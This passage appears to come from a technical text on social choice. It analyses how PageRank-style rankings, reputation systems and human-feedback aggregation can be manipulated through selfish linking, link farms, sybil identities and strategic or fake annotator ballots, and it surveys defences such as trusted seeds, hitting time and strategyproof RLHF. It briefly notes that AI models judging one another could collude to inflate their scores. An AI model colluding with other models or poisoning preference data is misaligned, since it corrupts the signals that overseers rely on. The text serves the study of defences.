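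Under these assumptions, standard training is therefore Condorcet consistent and pairwise majority consistent, but it violates Pareto because the labels can form a cycle. If several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority label, which implements the Copeland rule. With complete rankings and unrestricted scores, this method satisfies Pareto and all three majority axioms.

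These results are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues, who restrict the rewards to weighted sums of features. The two sets of results even support each other when each pair has one label. Ordinary training is then the same as training on majority labels, so pairwise majority consistency also holds for linear rewards.

Both positive results for single labels also hold for Rank Centrality with one imaginary win on each side. The balance equations place X above Y whenever X beats Y and does at least as well as Y against every third option. With single labels, a Condorcet winner meets this condition against each rival, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, every option meets it against each option below it. Without the imaginary wins, a Condorcet winner receives the entire score and the other options tie at zero.

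However, the majority in these theorems is one person's judgment of each pair. Suppose a developer has each pair judged by one voter, picked at random from the first set of 100 in this section. A, the Condorcet winner among the 100 voters, wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B wins both of its own 49% of the time. Most of the remaining cases are cycles. The theorem explains why a reward model agrees with its labels, but does not guarantee that the model agrees with most people. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a result of limited annotation budgets.

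They also argue that rankings are not enough for a language model, which produces each answer with some probability. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, always giving that answer ignores the other 40%. Their first requirement is that the probabilities match people's preferences whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits. Rank Centrality scores, used as probabilities, meet this requirement because they equal the Bradley–Terry strengths.

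A stricter requirement covers populations that do not fit the model. Its target probabilities come from dividing the voters into groups that do fit, finding the matching probabilities for each group, and averaging them in proportion to group size. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard reward modelling violates this requirement, and suggest approximating the target with each answer's share of first places. For the 100 voters above, those shares are 51% for A, 49% for B and 0% for C. Rank Centrality would instead produce A 34% of the time, B 54% and C 12%.

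## Raising one's own rank by changing links

The axioms discussed so far assume that votes are sincere. This is doubtful on a peer graph, because every voter is also a candidate and the owner of a page decides where it links. Under PageRank, an owner cannot raise a page's rank by repeating all its links, but can raise it a great deal by choosing them selfishly.

### Links that lead back

In the four-page example, B ranks third with a score of 5.93. B links only to C, and D links only to B. If B replaces its link to C with a link to D, its score rises to 11.10 and it ranks first. D comes second with 10.44, while A and C fall to 2.90 and 2.23. B gains no new incoming links, but its score now goes to D, the only page that passes everything back to B.

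To see why this works, recall that a page's score is the average number of visits it gets when one surfer starts from each page and stops for good with a probability of 15% before each click. Let h(v) be the average number of surfers who ever reach page v, including the one who starts there. Let r(v) be the probability that a surfer at v returns to v before stopping. A surfer who reaches v visits it 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) times on average, so

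PR(v) = h(v) / (1 − r(v))

The outgoing links of v cannot affect h(v), because no surfer uses them before reaching v, but they do determine the return probability r(v). For B, h is 3.08 whether it links to C or D. Linking to C gives a return probability of 0.48, since surfers have to come back through A, which sends half of them to C again. Linking to D raises it to 0.72. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) proves an equivalent relation and uses it to design a score that leaves out return visits.

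If a page cannot link to itself, the quickest return takes two clicks, so r is at most 0.85² = 0.7225. A page can therefore score up to 3.6 times as much as it would if nobody ever returned. The value of r depends on the average chance of returning from the pages it links to. Linking to a page with a below-average chance lowers r, so a page does best to link only where the chance is highest. An honest recommendation of an outside page usually lowers the recommender's own score.

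In *Manipulation of PageRank and Collective Hidden Markov Models*, Sheldon (2010) studies a game in which every node chooses its links to maximise its own PageRank. A typical best strategy is for a node to replace all its links with a single link to a node that already links to it. The second node then has a strong reason to drop its other links too. Some large, highly connected networks are stable, meaning that no node can gain by changing only its own links. But when nodes repeatedly switch to their best strategy, the network typically breaks up into single nodes, pairs and other small groups. Selfish linking thus distorts the ranking and also destroys the recommendations from which PageRank computes it.

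### Link farms

A spammer who controls many pages can combine selfish linking with the starting weights of those pages. Suppose a target page exchanges links with k other pages, called boosting pages, which have no other links. Each boosting page receives an equal part of the target's score t, so its own score is 1 + 0.85t/k. The target receives 85% of the score of all k pages:

t = 1 + 0.85k × (1 + 0.85t/k) = 1 + 0.85k + 0.85²t

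Solving for t gives

t = (1 + 0.85k) / (1 − 0.85²)

With 100 boosting pages, the target scores about 310, while an isolated page scores 1. If the target had no outgoing links, it would score 86. The boosting pages supply those 86 points through their starting weights, and the target's links back to those pages multiply that score by 3.6.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) prove in *Link Spam Alliances* that, for a given set of pages, a link farm gives its target page the highest possible score when every boosting page links only to the target and the target links only to boosting pages. The target's score is the same whether it links to one boosting page or to all of them, but linking to all of them helps a search engine discover the whole farm once it has found the target.

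Spammers also place links on pages they do not control, such as unmoderated bulletin boards. These links should all point to the target too. A link that carries 50 points before decay raises the target's score as much as 50 more boosting pages would.

### Alliances between farms

Spammers can do better still by connecting their farms. Suppose one has 100 boosting pages and another has 300. The scores of their targets depend on how they cooperate:

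| Arrangement | Target of the smaller farm | Target of the larger farm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate farms | 310 | 923 |
| All boosting pages exchange links with both targets | 616 | 616 |
| The two targets link only to each other | 1,094 | 1,186 |

Sharing the boosting pages averages the two scores, so the larger farm loses. When the targets link only to each other, both gain, because each target's new score is its former score plus 85% of the other's. The total score of all 402 pages is the same in every row, so the gain comes from the boosting pages, which no longer receive anything from the targets and fall to their starting weight of 1.

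In larger alliances, who benefits depends on the pattern of links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. If every target links to all the others, every target gains, and the smallest farm's gains most. Its score rises from about 3,100 to 27,700, while the score of the largest farm's target rises from about 30,600 to 34,700. If each target links only to the next one in a ring, the score of the largest farm's target falls to about 28,800, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the other members.

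Members can use the same calculations to decide when to admit a newcomer. If two allied farms have 20 and 10 boosting pages, both benefit from a third only if it has at least 16. Members thus have reason to reject small farms, although small farms have the most to gain from joining.

These structures also make farms easier to detect. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report a test that recomputes PageRank with starting weight only on pages known to be honest. The target of a farm then loses most of its score. On an August 2003 AltaVista search index of 31 million sites, the test flagged about 25,000 sites, and roughly 95% of them were targets of very large farms.

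### Groups that keep their trust inside

Collusion does not require fake pages. A group of established participants can gain simply by giving outsiders less trust than outsiders give the group. Take the plain walk without restarts, and let g be the group's share of the total score. Outsiders pass a share e of their score to the group, and the group passes a share d of its score to outsiders. In the stationary distribution the two flows are equal:

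g × d = (1 − g) × e, so g = e / (e + d)

If outsiders give the group 20% of their trust and the group gives outsiders 5%, the group ends up with 80% of the total. If the group also gave outsiders 20%, it would end up with 50%. For given percentages, the group's share doesn't depend on how many members it has or how they divide their trust among themselves. Models that judge one another's outputs could collude in the same way.

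Restarts weaken the effect. If the group has 10% of the starting weight and the decay factor is 0.85, its share is 51% instead of 80% with the same values of e and d. Even if the group passes no weight to outsiders, its share cannot exceed 58%, whereas without restarts it would eventually hold all the weight.

Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2004), in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion*, study such groups in systems like PageRank. They measure collusion by the *amplification factor*, which is a group's total score divided by the score that enters it from outside. If we count starting weight as coming from outside, the factor in the two-group case is

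1 / (1 − 0.85 × (1 − d))

A group that gives outsiders 80% of its trust has a factor of 1.2. At 5% the factor is 5.2, and at zero it reaches its maximum of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The two targets in the best alliance above reach this maximum, with a combined score of 2,280 from 342 points of outside support. Zhang and colleagues regard a group as colluding if its factor is close to the maximum.

The maximum depends only on the restart probability, so more frequent restarts reduce what collusion can achieve. Restarting more often from every page would also weaken honest indirect recommendations, but the walk could instead restart more often only from pages in groups with a high amplification factor. If it restarts 50% of the time from the colluding group's pages and 15% of the time from other pages, the group's share falls from 51% to 28%. This is still more than the 18.5% the group would have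 under ordinary restarts if it gave outsiders 80% of its trust.

Any such penalty can also affect innocent groups. Specialists in a small field may link mostly to one another because nobody else writes about their subject, and their amplification factor would look the same as that of a colluding group.

### Rules that leave a page's own rank alone

One could instead look for a rule under which no page can improve its rank by changing its links, as Altman did in his thesis, supervised by Tennenholtz. He defines a page's rank as the number of pages below it plus half the pages tied with it, counting the page itself. A ranking system is *incentive compatible* if no page can change its rank by changing its outgoing links. The definition has to rule out losses as well as gains, because a page that can lower its rank by one change could raise it by reversing that change.

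An example with two pages shows how demanding this requirement is. Without any links, fairness requires a tie, so each page has a rank of 1. If the first page links to the second, almost any sensible rule puts the second page ahead, and the first page's rank falls to 0.5. The first page can return to a rank of 1 by deleting its link. A rule can prevent this only if a link sometimes fails to help the page that receives it.

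Altman examines how much else has to go. He assumes *minimal fairness*, which requires all pages to tie when there are no links, and considers a weak and a strong version of three further properties:

- *Positive response* requires that a page not fall behind any other page when it gains a link. The strong version also requires the new link to break ties in its favour.
- *Monotonicity*, unlike the voting axiom of the same name, compares two pages in one graph. A page with all of another's voters must rank at least as high, and under the strong version strictly higher if it has additional voters.
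- *Union* requires that placing two unconnected graphs side by side not change the order within either. Under the strong version, the order within the first graph must also survive if its pages add links to the second.

The rule that ties all pages in every graph is incentive-compatible and minimally fair. Altman proves that no other such rule satisfies two of the weak properties at once, or any of the strong ones. PageRank with equal starting weights satisfies all three weak properties and the strong versions of the first two, so it must be manipulable.

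The rules that do satisfy one weak property are of little use. One of them ties all pages unless a particular page X links to a particular page Y, in which case Y moves to the top and a third page, Z, moves to the bottom. X always stays in the middle, so its link cannot raise its own rank, but no other page's links have any effect. Without minimal fairness, a rule can rank pages alphabetically, except that one page's link can reverse the order of two others. If some places may matter more to a page than others, for example if only first place matters, the only option that satisfies minimal fairness is to tie every page.

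As an exception, ranking pages by number of votes is incentive compatible when there are exactly three pages and each votes for one other. A page with two votes always comes first, and a page with none always comes last. A page with one vote either finishes in the middle or ties with both others, which count as the same rank. With four pages, this is no longer true. Suppose B votes for A, while C and D vote for B. If A votes for C, it ties with C for second place, but if A votes for B instead, it has second place to itself.

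If no useful rule is fully immune, the size of the possible gain matters. Under approval voting, which counts incoming links, a page with at most k outgoing links can improve its rank by at most k/2. Altman proves that no rule with strong monotonicity can guarantee a smaller limit. PageRank is far more vulnerable. Suppose 100 pages form a ring in which each links to the next, and all tie. If one page instead links back to the page that links to it, it moves into second place, ahead of 98 others. Under approval voting, the same change would improve its rank by at most half a place.

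Altman also constructs a rule under which at most one page in any graph can gain, and only by one place. It gives one designated page a special role:

1. The designated page's links divide the other pages into those it supports and those it does not. All supported pages rank above all unsupported ones.
2. Links from unsupported pages decide the order of the supported ones, and links from supported pages decide the order of the unsupported ones. A fixed order breaks ties.
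3. The rule then inserts the designated page above as many pages as link to it.

A page's links thus affect only the order of a group to which it does not belong, plus the place of the designated page. The page directly below the designated one may be able to overtake it by withdrawing a link, but no other page can raise its own rank by changing its links. The rule works by separating voters from candidates as far as a peer graph allows, and it can still produce every possible strict order. But it gives one page enormous power, and a designer would need an independent reason to trust that page.

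### Scoring a page by the first visit

Hopcroft and Sheldon take a less drastic approach. They keep the random surfer but ignore what happens after the first visit to a page. Their score for v is the probability that a surfer who starts at a random page reaches v before the first restart. With equal starting weights, this is h(v) divided by the number of pages. They call the method *hitting time* because the score also determines how long a restarting surfer takes to first reach v. If the score is p, the expected number of steps is (1 − p) / (0.15p).

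Under this method, a page cannot change its own score by changing its links, because they matter only after the surfer has reached the page. The table compares the two methods when B replaces its link to C with a link to D.

| Page | PageRank before | PageRank after | Hitting probability before | Hitting probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.61 | 2.90 | 0.797 | 0.463 |
| B | 5.93 | 11.10 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
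| C | 10.13 | 2.23 | 0.840 | 0.356 |
| D | 1.00 | 10.44 | 0.250 | 0.724 |

B's score stays at 0.770, but B still moves from third place to first because A and C lose the surfers who came through B when B withdraws its link. Hitting time therefore removes the reward for returning surfers but does not make the ranking incentive compatible. In the ring of 100 pages, the page that links back to its supporter still moves into second place.

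Hopcroft and Sheldon prove limits on this kind of sabotage. A page can take away only the part of a rival's score that comes from surfers who visited the page first, and this part cannot exceed the page's own score, so no page can overtake a rival whose score is at least twice its own. With a restart probability of 0.15, a page can catch up with at most 13 of the pages that score at least 1.5 times its own score, however large the graph. Within these limits, a page can still overtake rivals with nearly equal scores, which explains the result in the ring.

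The method takes more computation than PageRank. Hopcroft and Sheldon first compute PageRank, then run random walks from each page to estimate how often a surfer restarts before returning. Multiplying each page's PageRank by this estimate removes the return visits. Their bound calls for an average of about 71,000 steps per page to keep the error for a page below 10% with 99% confidence. They also describe a way to run all the walks together, so that a very large graph can be read from disk in order.

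A group of pages also cannot use its outgoing links to change the probability that a surfer reaches at least one of them, but its members can still help one another. Under hitting time, 86 surfers reach the target of a farm with 100 boosting pages, compared with a PageRank of 310. If the farm forms an alliance with an equal farm and the two targets link only to each other, 159 surfers reach each target. Except for the one who starts at the target itself, these surfers all start at other pages in the farms. A spammer therefore still has a reason to create pages if new pages come with their own starting weight.

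## Fake identities and the need for trusted starting points

The pages a spammer creates for a link farm are *sybils*, fake identities controlled by someone who already takes part. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no scoring formula that treats all participants alike can keep sybils from improving their owner's rank. A rule that resists sybils has to trust some participant more than the others from the start.

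### Copying the graph

Cheng and Friedman study reputation functions, which give every node in a peer graph a score. An attacker may create any number of sybils, link them to one another freely, and divide its existing incoming links among them, but it cannot make honest nodes add links. No reputation function has all three of these properties:

- *Symmetry*: renaming the nodes changes only which name goes with which score. PageRank with equal starting weights is symmetric.
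- *Nontriviality*: in at least one graph, two nodes have different scores.
- *Rank-sybilproofness*: if a node scores higher than the attacker, it still scores higher than the attacker and all of its sybils after the attack.

To prove this, take a graph in which w scores higher than v. Let v create one sybil for every node and link the sybils exactly as the originals are linked. The new graph has two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping the names of the halves leaves the graph unchanged, so by symmetry w and its copy have equal scores. The copy belongs to v, so v now controls a node that ties with w. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches a version in which the two halves share the attacker's own node.

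In the four-page example, D ranks last with a PageRank of 1, and C ranks first with 10.13. If D's owner copies all four pages, the copy of C also scores 10.13. D's owner then has one of the two highest-ranked pages, even though the links on the honest pages have not changed.

Copying the whole web would be impractical, but Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger form of the theorem that holds even if the attacker can add only one sybil. Limiting each person to a few accounts therefore does not restore the guarantee.

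The theorem counts a high-ranking sybil as a success for its owner. This makes sense for a seller who can trade under any account, but is too strict for someone who only wants to promote a particular page.

### Paths and flows from one viewpoint

A rule can defeat the copying attack by choosing one node, s, and scoring the others by how they connect to it. An attacker can copy s and its links, but the rule still starts from the original. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind are sybilproof. Loiseau discusses two examples, max-flow and PathRank.

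Max-flow treats the trust on each edge as the capacity of a pipe. A node's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the trusted starting node s. Any flow that reaches a sybil must cross an edge from an honest node to one of the attacker's identities, and honest nodes set the capacity of those edges. So none of these identities can score more than the attacker did with only one.

The attacker can still gain rank by blocking the flow to others. Suppose s trusts v with weight 3 and w with weight 2, and v trusts w with weight 2. Then w scores 4 and v scores 3. If v splits into two identities with no edge between them, the first can receive the trust from s while the second gives trust to w. Then w's score falls to 2, below the first identity's score of 3.

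PathRank prevents this by using only the shortest path from s to each node. If w is closer to s than v is, the shortest path to w cannot pass through v, so v cannot lengthen it. The sybils cannot get closer to s than v already was. PathRank therefore protects both scores and ranks.

### What a seed does to a link farm

PageRank can also favour chosen nodes, through its starting weights. A node that receives starting weight because someone believes it to be honest is a *trusted seed*. When every page had a starting weight of 1, a target that exchanged links with 100 boosting pages scored about 310. If only the target has starting weight, the boosting pages merely return what the target sends them, and its score t satisfies

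t = 1 + 0.85² × t, so t = 1 / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.6

The number of boosting pages no longer appears in the equation, so a million sybils raise the target's score no more than one does. A target without starting weight depends entirely on links from outside the farm. If those links give it one point after decay, the farm can again raise that to 3.6 points. If no path leads from a seed to the farm, every page in the farm scores zero.

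Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen applied this idea to web search in 2004 with TrustRank. Experts inspect a small set of sites, and those they judge honest receive all the starting weight. The method relies on honest sites rarely linking to spam. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Personalized Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2010) set a stricter requirement that no participant except the seed can gain by turning malicious, even if nobody detects it.

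### Each participant as a seed

Each participant can serve as the seed for their own ranking, so participants don't have to agree on a common set of seeds. *Personalised PageRank* gives all the starting weight to the participant who wants the ranking, so the random surfer always restarts there. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) adapts hitting time in the same way, starting every surfer at that participant instead of at a random node.

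The table shows both methods from D's viewpoint. In the attack, A drops its links to B and C and exchanges links with one sybil.

| Page | Personalised PageRank before | Personalised PageRank after | Personalised hitting time before | Personalised hitting time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.85 | 2.21 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| B | 1.64 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 2.18 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
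| Sybil | – | 1.88 | – | 0.52 |

Personalised PageRank moves A from second place to first because surfers keep returning to it. Personalised hitting time doesn't count return visits, and surfers from D reach B and C before A, so the attack has no effect on the original pages.

Liu and colleagues work out the best attack on each method for someone who wants to raise their own score and lower everyone else's. They assume that honest participants never link to sybils. In every case, the attacker should drop all links to others. What else helps depends on the method:

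| Method | Where the surfer restarts | Best number of sybils | Best links |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Any node | As many as possible | Attacker and sybils link to each other |
| Hitting time | Any node | As many as possible | Sybils link to the attacker |
| Personalised PageRank | The viewer | One | Attacker and sybil link to each other |
| Personalised hitting time | The viewer | None | None |

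Ordinary hitting time remains vulnerable because surfers can start at sybils. If a node with a score of 0.1 creates enough sybils to make up half of the graph, its score rises to 0.475, because half of the surfers start at a sybil and 85% of those go straight to the node.

Under personalised hitting time, attackers cannot change their own scores at all, though they can still harm rivals. Let x(i, j) be the score of j from i's viewpoint. By dropping links, j can reduce the score of a rival k by at most

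x(i, j) × x(j, k)

The first factor is the chance that a surfer starting at i reaches j, and the second is the chance that a surfer at j then reaches k. With a decay factor of 0.85, the second factor is at most 0.85, so j cannot overtake a rival whose score is more than 1.85 times its own.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in simulated communities whose members differ in how reliably they complete transactions. They measured how well the scores separated reliable members from unreliable ones. When strategic members created sybils, personalised hitting time did better than the other three methods. The large gap between it and ordinary hitting time surprised the researchers, since the two differ only in where the surfer starts.

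They left out max-flow and shortest-path rules because earlier work had found them less informative than PageRank and hitting time when nobody cheats. Those rules resist attacks partly by using less of the information in the graph, which they do even when everyone is honest.

### Axioms for personalised rankings

Altman and Tennenholtz approach the problem through axioms. A personalised ranking system takes a graph and a source node, the viewer, and ranks all nodes from the source's viewpoint. They propose four requirements:

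- *Self-confidence*: the source ranks strictly above everyone else.
- *Strong quasi-transitivity*: this is the weakened form of transitivity from the earlier impossibility result, applied to every node except the source.
- *Ranked independence*: the order of two nodes depends only on how their voters rank. This applies to nodes that a path from the source reaches, again excluding the source.
- *Strong incentive compatibility*: no node can improve its position by changing its outgoing links or creating sybils. Having fewer nodes above it or breaking a tie in its favour both count as improvements.

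Personalised PageRank fails the last three axioms for every decay factor. It guarantees self-confidence only if the decay factor is below one half. Otherwise, if the source links to a page that links only to itself, that page scores at least as high as the source. In the table above, D ranks last when D is the source.

The rules that satisfy all four axioms form a family called the *strong count systems*. They rank nodes first by distance from the source. Among nodes at the same distance, the one whose strongest voter is stronger ranks higher. If the strongest voters tie, the rule may compare how many voters of that strength each node has, or it may leave some or all ties unbroken. The simplest rule in the family uses only distance.

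For example, suppose the source links to P, Q and R. P and Q link to X, and R links to Y. X and Y are both two steps from the source, so the pure distance rule ties them. Their voters also all tie, so a rule that counts the best voters ranks X, which has two, above Y, which has one.

Like PathRank, these rules resist manipulation because a node's position depends only on links from nodes closer to the source, and neither the attacker nor its sybils can supply such links to the attacker. Altman found almost no useful rules without a source that were immune even to changes in links. Rules with a source that resist such changes and satisfy the other three axioms also resist sybils.

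In return, they discard much of the evidence. A stranger recommended by one friend always ranks above a stranger recommended by a hundred friends of friends. Altman and Tennenholtz also point out that in a typical social network, so many people are two or three steps away that distance alone barely distinguishes among them. Giving up ranked independence allows a rule that breaks ties in distance by the number of shortest paths from the source.

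The incentive axiom also protects only nodes that already rank at least as high as the attacker. An attacker three steps from the source can place a million sybils at four steps, ahead of every honest node at five. If each high-ranking account earns a reward, the attacker benefits even though their own rank stays the same.

### When every sybil can collect a reward

*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies communities where fake identities matter, such as file-sharing networks. Participants do work for one another, report it, and use the reports to decide whom to help next. An accounting mechanism uses these reports to score each participant's net contribution. Receiving work lowers an account's score, so an attacker with many accounts can receive work through one until its score is used up, then switch to another.

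Seuken and Parkes call a sybil attack *strongly beneficial* if it brings in work at no cost, or if the ratio of work received to work done grows without limit as the attacker repeats it. They argued that such an attack exists against every accounting mechanism that meets four conditions:

- Participants who have neither done nor received work do not affect anyone else's score.
- Renaming everyone except the viewer only renames the scores.
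- In at least one situation, a single report from a known participant raises a stranger's score above the default.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting work.

The second condition allows the viewer a special position, so the result still applies with personalisation. Suppose Ann gives some weight to Bob's reports because he has worked for her. Carol, whom Ann doesn't know, works for Bob. Bob reports this, and Ann then does some work for Carol. Bob could instead invent Dave and report that Dave did the same work. Ann could not tell the difference, so she would work for Dave, and Bob would receive work for nothing.

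*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) objected to the words "for nothing". Ann listens to Bob only because he has worked for her, and Stannat and colleagues count that work as part of the attack. Inventing one fake identity, Dave, then brings a finite gain for a finite amount of work, so the attack is not strongly beneficial. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues then derived new impossibility results from stronger conditions on how scores respond to reports.

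After this correction, the main concern is how many strangers Bob can vouch for. Under max-flow, if Ann's trust in Bob is 10, Bob can give each of 100 sybils a score of 10. Max-flow still limits each sybil's score to at most Bob's, but their combined score grows with every new sybil.

Seuken and Parkes (2014) had already used an assumption of this kind in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*. Under *strong transitive trust*, a participant who has done a fixed amount of work can vouch for any number of newcomers, each of whom then receives work. Seuken and Parkes showed that every mechanism with this property is open to strongly beneficial attacks. Such a mechanism remains open to these attacks despite the 2021 objection, because the work Bob must do stays fixed while his gain keeps growing.

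They also found a mechanism with a weaker form of transitive trust that resists strongly beneficial attacks, but any mechanism with this form of trust still allows attacks whose gain is limited relative to the effort they take. A community that wants to accept recommendations from strangers therefore has to tolerate some gain from fake identities.

### Limiting the gain

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to limit how much an attacker can profit from sybils. It defines a method as *sybil tolerant* if the sybils' total score stays below a fixed multiple of the score that the attacker's identities earned through real contributions, however many sybils the attacker adds.

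Restarts limit how many visits sybils can receive in a personalised random walk. With a decay factor of 0.85, a surfer who reaches the attacker makes at most 5.7 further visits on average before restarting. A long chain of sybils can receive nearly all of these visits, and no other arrangement can exceed that limit. Nasrulin and colleagues describe such chains as a weakness of personalised hitting time, and the same calculation gives the size of that weakness.

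MeritRank tightens the limit with additional forms of decay. *Transitivity decay* reduces trust as it passes through more intermediaries, and *connectivity decay* reduces it in poorly connected parts of the graph. Nasrulin and colleagues tested the method on more than 150 weeks of interactions among participants in MakerDAO, an organisation that runs on a blockchain. Both gave high tolerance to sybils. A third kind of decay, which gives less weight to older feedback, reduced it.

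A limit on scores does not always limit rewards. Stannat and colleagues point out that personalised PageRank scores, expressed as shares, can never exceed one. An attacker can still obtain unlimited work for a fixed amount of effort by exchanging heavily weighted links with a single sybil. If the participant with the highest score receives the whole reward, a small increase in score may be enough to win it.

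### Who chooses the seeds

All of these defences depend on someone choosing where trust begins. Tang objects that it is unclear where trusted seeds come from and how anyone can ensure that none is malicious. If one of ten equally weighted seeds links only to its own sybils, and they link only to one another and back to it, the seed and its sybils together keep at least 10% of the total score.

Even honest seeds create inequality. If A is the only seed in the four-page example, D scores zero and its link to B has no effect. D may be an honest newcomer, but it has no incoming links, so the rule cannot distinguish it from a sybil. Giving every page equal starting weight would make D's link count, but also the links of every sybil.

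Personalisation lets participants choose their own starting points, but it produces a separate ranking for each participant. A group that needs one ranking still has to combine them. Adding up everyone's personalised PageRank scores gives the same ranking as ordinary PageRank with equal starting weights, which again counts each fake identity as a participant. Someone therefore has to decide whose viewpoints to include, for instance by verifying identities or, when AI models judge one another, by using human judges as starting points.

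Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that a decentralised reputation system can have at most two of three properties: it works for any kind of contribution, it relies on no trusted party, and it fully resists sybils. A trusted party can check identities. Cryptographic proofs can replace that party for contributions a computer can verify, such as storage, but they cannot measure most human work. Peer feedback works for any contribution and needs no trusted party, but it does not fully resist sybils.

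A community may not need to agree on who is honest. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once.

Trust among voters can also protect a vote on options outside the peer graph, where fake accounts, like fake annotators, could otherwise outvote real people. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that collects votes on online content through a network of trust links among users. However many accounts an attacker creates, the number of bogus votes that count is, with high probability, at most the number of trust links from honest users to those accounts.

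## Annotators who vote strategically or many times

Developers who collect comparisons from annotators rarely have a trust network like the one SumUp uses. Annotators can misreport their preferences, and anyone with several accounts can vote several times.

### Adding ballots to a comparison graph

PageRank limits the effect of repeated links from one page, but on a comparison graph this limit applies to each option's defeats, not to each annotator's votes. A ballot that ranks A over B over C adds one vote to each of three edges, and a copy from a fake account adds another vote to each. Trusted seeds do not help either, because annotators' accounts have no scores that could limit their votes.

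Take again the 100 voters of whom 50 rank A over B over C, one ranks A over C over B, and 49 rank B over C over A. Rank Centrality puts B first. Suppose someone adds x fake ballots that rank A over B over C. The balance equations then give A and B scores in the ratio

(51 + x) × (151 + 2x) to 49 × (249 + 3x)

A overtakes B at x = 28. These ballots partly help B, because they rank it above C. If they rank B last instead, the right-hand side becomes 49 × (249 + x), and 19 ballots are enough. The table compares these numbers with those for the Borda count, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training follows.

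| Ballots needed to make A win | Rank Centrality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Fake ballots ranking A over B over C | 28 | 47 |
| Fake ballots ranking A over C over B | 19 | 24 |
| Real voters switching from A over B over C to A over C over B | 46 | 47 |

Adding 52 fake ballots that rank C over A over B would make C win under Rank Centrality, although none of the 100 real voters put C first. One could see the fake ballots that make A win as correcting the result, since a majority prefers A anyway, but that defense does not extend to the ballots for C.

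The last row of the table shows voters who use no fake accounts and sincerely rank A first, but falsely rank B last. In a close contest, one such voter is enough to change the winner. If five voters rank A over B over C, 46 rank A over C over B, and 49 rank B over C over A, B wins narrowly. If one of the five moves B to last place, A wins.

An attacker needs even fewer fake votes when the data are incomplete, because Rank Centrality uses only vote shares. If only five annotators compared two answers and all preferred the same one, six fake votes would reverse the majority, and the pair would count as much as one with a thousand votes.

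### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other voters report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few voting rules have this property. Their theorem covers rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule picks a single winner without using chance.
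- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- At least three options can win.

The only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

Dropping a condition allows other rules. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. If the rule may use chance, it can pick a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, since a ballot matters only when its owner is picked. Another approach, which *Aggregation* covers, is to restrict the preferences voters may have. Suppose the options lie on a line and, of any two options on the same side of their favourite, each voter prefers the closer one. Electing the median of the reported favourites is then strategyproof. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can move the median only by reporting a favourite to its right, which moves the result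 further from the one they want.

### Strategyproof training on human feedback

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that annotators who understand the aggregation rule may have reasons to misreport, so a developer has to design data collection with their incentives in mind. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what such a design can achieve in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k annotators values an output by a weighted sum of d known features and judges n fixed pairs. A strategic annotator answers as if their weights were different. The developer wants a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) that maximises the annotators' average reward.

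They show that two existing methods for combining diverse feedback are not strategyproof. One estimates the weight each annotator gives to each feature of an output, then maximises total reward. Suppose the first annotator gives feature 1 a weight of 1, the second gives feature 2 a weight of 1, and neither cares about the other feature. Output P has the features (0.5, 0.5) and output Q has (0.75, 0). The total reward is 1 for P and 0.75 for Q, so the method picks P. If the first annotator pretends to give feature 2 a weight of −1, the totals become 0.5 for P and 0.75 for Q. The method then picks Q, which raises the first annotator's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

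A single strategic annotator can also reduce the true total from near its maximum to almost zero. In the proof's example, the annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, and the method picks an output with a lot of that feature and almost nothing else. The example depends on the other annotators' preferences being so weak that together they are only as strong as the one false report. It establishes a worst case, but is little evidence of how much harm a typical liar could do.

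Preventing such lies altogether can lead to much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method does at least k times worse than the best policy in some cases. For example, a method that follows one annotator may choose an output that only this annotator likes, even when another output is almost as good for this annotator and ideal for everyone else.

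They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's comparisons to estimate that annotator's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

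An annotator who already reports a positive weight for a feature cannot increase their influence by reporting a larger one. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i gains from lying at most

constant × κ(i) × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

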